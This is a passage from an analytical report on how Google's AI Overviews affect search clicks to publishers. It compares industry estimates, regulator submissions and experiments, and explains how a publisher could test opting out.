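This is better than comparing the two groups in a single month, because it allows for any difference between them in 2023. It still assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without AI Overviews, and the large fall in the comparison group makes that assumption important. Law attributes that fall to other features that answer queries on the results page. If those features spread faster on the terms that later got AI Overviews, the 58% estimate is too high. The logging error that inflated Search Console impressions from May 2025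 could also have lowered both rates, and would distort the estimate if it affected one group more.

Law writes that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks that a top page could historically earn, but his own figures imply about 30. Of every 100 clicks in 2023, about 49 disappeared for reasons that also affected the comparison group. The other 51 would have remained without AI Overviews, but only about 22 remained with them.

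The estimate also depends on which month is measured. Applying Law's method to Seer's table, with January 2025 as the starting point, gives a loss of 64% in December 2025 but 47% in February 2026.

Both firms sell help with the problem they measure. Seer advises companies to win more links in AI Overviews, and Law's article promotes an Ahrefs tool for finding them. Ahrefs' *New Research*, a press release, presents the 58% as a loss that AI Overviews cause for websites, although Law's article at first says only that AI Overviews correlate with lower click rates. A website would lose 58% of its search clicks only if all those clicks came from top listings on searches with AI Overviews. To its credit, Seer reported a recovery that contradicted its own forecast.

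### Records from single publishers

A publisher's own records avoid averaging across unrelated sites. PPA's *How Google AI offerings are harming publishers* describes three cases that the Professional Publishers Association gave the CMA in 2025. The most dramatic concerns a lifestyle magazine's article on how to get rid of an insect. Its click-through rate on that query fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year. The article stayed on the first page and its impressions were fairly steady, but the query now triggered an AI Overview with full instructions.

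This is good evidence about that query because it compares the same article and search at two times. A reader who only wants to know where to put the vinegar now has little reason to open the page. But the association chose the example to persuade a regulator, and the magazine's other articles may have lost far less.

The association's second case covers a car publisher's articles that ranked first in the ordinary results. Their click-through rate fell from 2.76% to 1.71%, and traffic to them fell by 25%. The association blames AI Overviews, but its account does not compare these articles with similar ones on searches without an AI Overview.

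A publisher of product reviews gave the association a much smaller estimate of the loss for a whole site. It calculated that AI Overviews had reduced the site's visits by 2.9% to 7.7% and its revenue by 2.4% to 6.5%. It estimated that search visits to its reviews and "best" lists had fallen by 7.5% to 18.7%.

The publisher seems to have calculated the last range by multiplying two others. It said that AI Overviews appeared on 30% to 37% of searches, and that click-through rates were 25% to 50% lower on those searches. Multiplying the low figures gives 7.5%, and multiplying the high ones gives 18.5%. If the publisher used this method, it attributed the whole difference in click-through rates to AI Overviews, so its estimate has the same selection problem as Pew's raw figures.

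The problem is probably worse in the figures from DMG Media, the Daily Mail's owner. Its *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation* gives a UK desktop click-through rate of 25.23% on searches without an AI Overview and 2.79% on searches with one, which is 89% lower. The search analytics firm Authoritas tracked these searches in June and July 2025. DMG Media also told the CMA that AI Overviews often replace the Top Stories row six to nine hours after a story breaks, when it stops trending. Searches with an AI Overview may therefore tend to be about older news, which fewer people want to read in full. The company also said that many readers type "Daily Mail" into Google to reach its homepage. If the tracked searches include those, they would raise the click-through rate for whichever group they fall into.

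DMG Media used the same kind of comparison to dispute Google's claim that AI Overviews bring better visits. It found that visitors to its top 100 article pages with AI Overviews spent less time on the site and left sooner than visitors to its top 100 without. Again, the two groups of articles may have differed in other ways. The comparison also includes visitors who came through ordinary listings, so it does not measure the quality of AI clicks.

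Despite outside tracking, DMG Media still asked for Google's data in its 2026 response, *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services*. It wanted impressions and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode separately.

Traffic losses vary widely across publishers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an estimate that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%, and a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after losing 90% of its traffic. An average of the two would describe neither site. As in Schwartz's sample, one site dominated part of Seer's, supplying 47% of the impressions for informational queries where the AI Overview did not link to the brand. The click-through rate for those queries was 0.94% with that site included and about 1.61% without it. Seer Interactive warns that "aggregate benchmarks will mislead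 you" and tells companies to use their own data.

### Removing the AI answer and opting out of it

Even if a publisher could solve the selection problem and had figures for its own site, it would know only how AI answers had affected its traffic. It still wouldn't know the effect of opting out, because the AI answer usually stays on the page without the publisher's link.

| What people see | AI clicks | Ordinary clicks | Total |
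|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| An AI answer that links to the newspaper | 300 | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| An AI answer after the newspaper opts out | 0 | 1,600 + R | 1,600 + R |

The newspaper loses 2,100 clicks to the AI answer, the difference between the first two rows. Opting out moves it from the second row to the third, and it gains visits only if R is more than 300. The newspaper could know its loss exactly without knowing whether R is 50 or 1,000.

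Agarwal and Sen, who ran a randomised experiment on AI Overviews, also doubt that an opt-out would solve the problem. They argue that publishers are unlikely to receive any traffic when an AI Overview is present, whether they opt in or out. That is overstated, since people in Pew's panel still clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. But Agarwal and Sen also found that links inside AI Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks, which suggests that the average publisher has few AI clicks to lose by opting out.

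Seer's comparison of brands that an AI Overview links to with brands it does not link to is closer to the choice publishers face, because the AI answer is on the page in both cases. On informational queries, linked brands got 20,743 clicks per million impressions and unlinked brands got 9,445. The gap of about 11,300 clicks, which a publisher might take as its loss from opting out, shrinks to about 4,600 without the one account that dominates the unlinked group. Some of the remaining gap may exist because linked brands are better known, as with the Seer figures that Cohen and Davies cited.

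For a site that Google cannot easily replace, estimates such as Law's may be more useful. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that Google says it shows AI Overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". If the only good source on a rare plant disease opted out, Google might stop showing an AI Overview for searches about it. The site would then move from the second row of the table to the first.

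## Experiments that switch the AI features off

A site can measure the effect of opting out most directly by doing it and counting its clicks. Cyrus Shepard, who writes the search marketing newsletter Zyppy Signal, tried this on his own site between the end of August and early November 2026, opting out for 28 days and then opting back in. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) estimates that the AI features had supplied about 21% of the site's clicks from Google Search.

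### One site's 28-day test

Before the test, the site had 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of all its impressions in Search. The AI impressions fell to zero within an hour of the change and came back almost as quickly when Shepard reversed it. Google did not yet report AI clicks, so he compared the site's total clicks in the two periods and used the difference to estimate its click-through rate in the AI features. His estimate was about 0.9%, with a range of 0.7% to 1.1%, compared with about 0.4% for the site overall.

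The 21% follows from these figures. Of every 100,000 impressions, about 10,000 were in the AI features, and they brought 90 clicks at a click-through rate of 0.9%. All 100,000 brought 400 clicks at the overall rate of 0.4%. The AI features' share of clicks is therefore 90 ÷ 400, or 22.5%, which is as close to 21% as the rounded figures allow. Shepard's range for the AI click-through rate would put the share between 17.5% and 27.5%.

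He also concluded that the site had lost some ordinary clicks by opting out. Its click-through rate in the ordinary results was about 2.3% higher, in relative terms, when it also appeared in AI answers, perhaps because people trust a site more when they see it twice. Adding these clicks brought his estimate of the total loss to 23%. In the calculation of R − A, this would make R negative, because for every 1,000 clicks the site would lose about 20 ordinary clicks as well as 210 AI clicks. A publisher that opted out could then lose more than its AI clicks.

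The evidence for this lift is thin. Shepard's figures imply 20 to 40 clicks a day, or roughly 840 in 28 days, of which about 660 were ordinary clicks. A 2.3% lift on 660 clicks is 15 clicks, and chance would move a count of 660 by more than 25 about a third of the time. Shepard found the lift was strongest on pages that appeared most in AI answers, which fits his explanation. But those pages probably also had the most AI clicks. If he underestimated AI clicks, the missing ones would look like extra ordinary clicks on the same pages. Southern (2026) more cautiously called it a "possible lift" in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*.

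The total loss of 23% is more reliable but still rough. If Shepard compared two 28-day periods, the true loss could be anywhere from about 14% to 32% because of chance alone. He also had no control group, such as a similar site that stayed in, so a ranking update or a popular article in either period would have distorted the result. Opting back in helps a little, because any other cause would have had to begin and end with the test. Shepard warns that this was one experiment on one site, and that he had worked to win links in AI answers, so other sites may depend on them much less.

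His estimate is at least plausible given the click data Google released a month later. Schwartz's site, which covers the same subject, also had a higher rate in the AI features than overall. Shepard can now use Google's data to check how he divided the loss. If AI clicks are 30% of his site's total and the loss really was 23%, opting out won back some ordinary clicks. If they are 15%, the ordinary results lost more clicks than he thought.

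The test also suggests that AI links explain little of the almost threefold gap Seer found between linked and unlinked sites. Switching the AI links to Shepard's site off and on changed its ordinary rate by about 2%, if at all.

### How many sites have opted out

There appears to be no public count of the sites that have opted out, and most publishers who have spoken about it say they have not. Abu-Fadel reported that Chris Dicker, chief executive of Trusted Reviews owner Candr Media, said in the autumn that "everyone is holding off". Josh Muncke, who runs generative AI at The Economist Group, had not tested the setting either and wanted to make "structured, data-driven" decisions.

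Dicker expected the click data to arrive just before Black Friday, when a site that earns money from shopping advice would least want to experiment. It arrived four days after Black Friday, with the Christmas season still to run. A publisher like his might reasonably wait until January, so low take-up in December would be a poor guide to whether publishers want to leave.

David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on AI standards, offers another explanation. He thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they stay in voluntarily instead of holding out for another form of payment. This year Google has made links in AI Overviews and AI Mode more prominent and added rows of recent articles. If Buttle is right, A will grow as Google improves its links, and a publisher that measures in January what it loses by opting out may find the loss is larger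 by the summer.

### The Top Stories rows inside AI Overviews

Shepard's site does not depend on breaking news, but a newspaper that opts out could also lose headlines in Top Stories, according to John Shehata, who founded the tracking company NewzDash and used to run audience development at the magazine publisher Condé Nast. In *Top Stories in AI Overviews*, Shehata (2026) reasons that the opt-out covers AI Overviews, so a site that opts out would almost certainly lose its place in any Top Stories row inside one. He calls this a "high-confidence interpretation" that nobody has confirmed.

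Google had "not said either way" when the claim appeared, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (2026), and still had not confirmed it on 1 December. Google's help page describes what happens to a site's links in each feature as a whole, but doesn't mention the rows within a feature.

How many clicks a publisher would lose by opting out depends on what Google does with the rest of the page. In the results that NewzDash tracked, Google showed the row either inside the AI Overview or on its own, never in both places. Google could give the publisher's place in the row to a rival, and the publisher would lose those clicks. Google could also move the row out of the AI Overview, and the publisher would still be eligible to appear in it. Nobody has published figures comparing clicks on the two versions, so it is also uncertain how many clicks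 a place in the AI Overview's row brings.

The risk also varies widely by subject. The table shows the share of Top Stories rows that NewzDash found inside AI Overviews when it tracked trending news searches.

| Subject | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 35.05% | 31.52% |
| World news | 31.79% | 18.90% |
| Sport | 16.45% | 21.05% |
| Business | 17.54% | 17.30% |
| Health | 1.52% | 0% |

A celebrity magazine therefore faces a much greater risk than a health site. Small differences between topics may be due to chance, since the sample sizes are unknown.

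Publishers could settle Shehata's question more easily than the question about traffic, because they would only need to look at the results page. Southern suggested that a news publisher exclude one section, such as opinion, and watch whether its places in Top Stories change. Testing the entertainment section would settle it sooner, since about a third of entertainment rows are inside AI Overviews. If the section's headlines disappeared from those rows but kept appearing in the separate ones, Shehata would be right. NewzDash said in July that it planned to test this.

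Shehata thinks the larger danger is in Discover, which supplies 70% or more of Google traffic for many of the publishers he works with. The click data that Wilson-Beales examined gives some reason to doubt this, since a publisher can rely heavily on Discover and still get few clicks from its AI features.

### Hiding AI Overviews from some users

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a much larger and more careful experiment than Shepard's, though on a different question. In January 2026, the researchers recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Chrome on a desktop computer and agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group, of 396 people, saw Google as usual. For the second group, of 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill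 the gap. It sent the third group, of 295, to AI Mode whenever they searched.

Random assignment deals with the selection problem that weakens the comparisons by Pew and others. The extension recorded when Google would have shown an AI Overview, even when it hid the overview from the user, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without one. Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches.

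| Searches | Clicks per search, AI Overview shown | Clicks per search, AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All that triggered an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| AI Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| AI Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% on the searches where they appeared. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks from anywhere on the page except adverts, so this figure already accounts for clicks on links inside the Overviews. The share of searches without such a click rose from 54% to 72%. In a revised version of the study from June, the fall in clicks is 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

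Searches that did not trigger an AI Overview served as a check, because the extension had nothing to remove from them. On these searches, the difference between the two groups' click rates was too small to distinguish from chance (0.63 clicks per search against 0.66). The two groups also made about the same number of searches, which counts against the idea that AI Overviews make up for lost clicks by encouraging people to search more, at least over two weeks.

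The 38% figure applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches, people who saw AI Overviews averaged 0.52 clicks per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 averaged by people who did not see them. The 19% figure is the better starting point for a publisher whose readers arrive through a typical mix of searches.

The experiment also suggests that the earlier estimates were not wildly wrong. An AI Overview at the top of the page roughly halved clicks on the first ordinary result, from 0.23 per search to 0.12. Law had estimated a 58% loss for the top result.

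People sent to AI Mode made only 0.36 clicks per search, but many of them uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed may have been the ones who liked AI answers most, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory. The study also leaves out phones, where an AI Overview fills more of the screen.

For a publisher considering the opt-out, the experiment's main limitation is that the extension removed the entire AI answer, which opting out usually doesn't do. The extra 0.23 clicks per search went to websites of every kind, and people made them because there was nothing above the results to satisfy them. A publisher that opts out can't expect a share of those clicks while the answer remains.

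An experiment with a similar extension could mimic an opt-out more closely by leaving the AI Overview in place and hiding only one publisher's links. It still wouldn't show how Google would rewrite the answer without that publisher's pages. It would also need far more participants, because the 396 who used Google as usual made only about 20,000 clicks in total, across the whole web.

### Wikipedia before and after AI Overviews

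Google's staggered release of AI Overviews created another experiment. Google introduced the feature to all US users in May 2024 but only began releasing it in the European Union in 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this gap to study Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of search-engine visits to each article. The study compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and about 530,000 with their French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024.

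Search visits to Wikipedia fell in English, German and French after May 2024, but English visits fell further, by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia is one of the sites that AI answers link to most often, but those links did not make up for the lost visits.

These percentages understate the fall in visits from Americans, who account for only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic. If the whole fall came from the US, visits from there fell by about 13%. The true figure is probably lower, because Google extended AI Overviews to other countries during 2024, including some where people read Wikipedia in English.

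The method assumes that without AI Overviews, visits to the English articles would have moved in step with visits to the others. English and German did move closely together before May 2024, and a test with a mock launch date in March found no effect. But the finding is fairly fragile, because it holds only if visits in the different languages did not diverge for other reasons by more than 40% of their largest change before the launch (35% for French). A comparison with Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.53%, three times as large. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use it only to support the direction of the effect, because the Japanese readership is so different and the comparison ends in July 2024. The direction is therefore easier to trust than the exact size.

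Reddit seems to have had the opposite experience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan discuss a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that Reddit communities had more comments and more people commenting after exposure to AI Overviews. The finding is about comments rather than visits, but the contrast is plausible. Reddit often appears as a source in AI Overviews without ranking near the top of the ordinary results, so it had fewer ordinary clicks to lose and more to gain from the links. Such a site would have a large A and be unlikely to have a large R, so it would probably be worse off if it opted out, even if AI answers harmed most other publishers.

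### How a publisher could test its own pages

Publishers will be able to run a proper experiment on the opt-out itself once Google offers page-level control, which is due in March 2027. A publisher could randomly divide several thousand similar pages into two groups, opt one group out, and compare the total clicks each group gets from Google, counting both the AI features and the ordinary results.

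| | Weekly clicks before | Weekly clicks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opted-out pages | 10,000 | 9,200 | −800 |
| Pages left in | 10,000 | 9,700 | −300 |

The opted-out pages lost 800 clicks, while the pages that stayed opted in lost 300. The publisher can attribute 300 of the lost clicks to whatever affected both groups, such as a quiet week for news. The estimated effect of opting out is therefore a loss of 500 clicks a week (−800 − (−300) = −500). Shepard had only the equivalent of the first row, which covers the opted-out pages, and would have attributed all 800 lost clicks to the opt-out.

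The −500 is a direct estimate of R − A for those pages, the clicks won back in the ordinary results minus the AI clicks given up. With Google's click data, the publisher can now separate the two. If the opted-out pages had been getting 700 AI clicks a week, A is 700 and R must be 200, so the publisher won back two clicks for every seven it gave up. It could not learn this from Google's reports or the outside studies alone.

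One week of data would not be enough. Even if every click were independent, chance could move the −500 by almost 400 in either direction. Using four weeks of data before the change and four after would reduce that to about 190. Real clicks vary more, because one article can suddenly attract thousands of readers. The publisher could first keep both groups in the AI features for a month and measure how far apart their clicks drift. If they often differ by 500 clicks a week, the experiment needs more pages or more time.

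Seasonal news can skew the results if it affects one group of pages more than the other. Random assignment makes this unlikely with thousands of pages, but a smaller site could end up with most of its football coverage in one group just as the season finishes. It could avoid this by pairing pages on the same subject, with similar ages and past clicks, and opting out one of each pair at random. Most news articles lose their readers within days, which leaves little to compare before and after the opt-out. A newspaper could instead assign each new article to a group at random when it publishes it, and compare the two groups' clicks over their first week.

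Google says the setting takes a day or two to take effect for most content, and counting clicks during that delay can also distort the result. If the opted-out pages stayed in AI answers for the first two days of a week, a true loss of 700 clicks a week would look like a loss of 500. The publisher can avoid this by starting the count once the AI performance report shows no impressions for those pages.

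The hardest problem is that pages from the same site compete with each other. A newspaper may have six articles about one court case. If it opts out three, Google may link to the other three in its AI answer, and those pages will gain clicks they would not have had without the experiment. In the example, perhaps 200 of the 9,700 clicks on the pages left in came this way. Without those 200, the pages left in would have had 9,500 clicks, and the measured effect of opting out would have been −300 instead of −500. A newspaper that relied on the test would overestimate the clicks it would lose by opting out completely, because none of its pages could then gain clicks from the others' removal.

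The remedy is to assign whole stories instead of single pages, so that all six articles about the case go into the same group. This leaves fewer units to randomise and makes the test slower. A publisher with a separate folder for each town could do something similar today by opting out the folders for a random half of the towns. Articles about different towns seldom answer the same search, so they would rarely replace each other.
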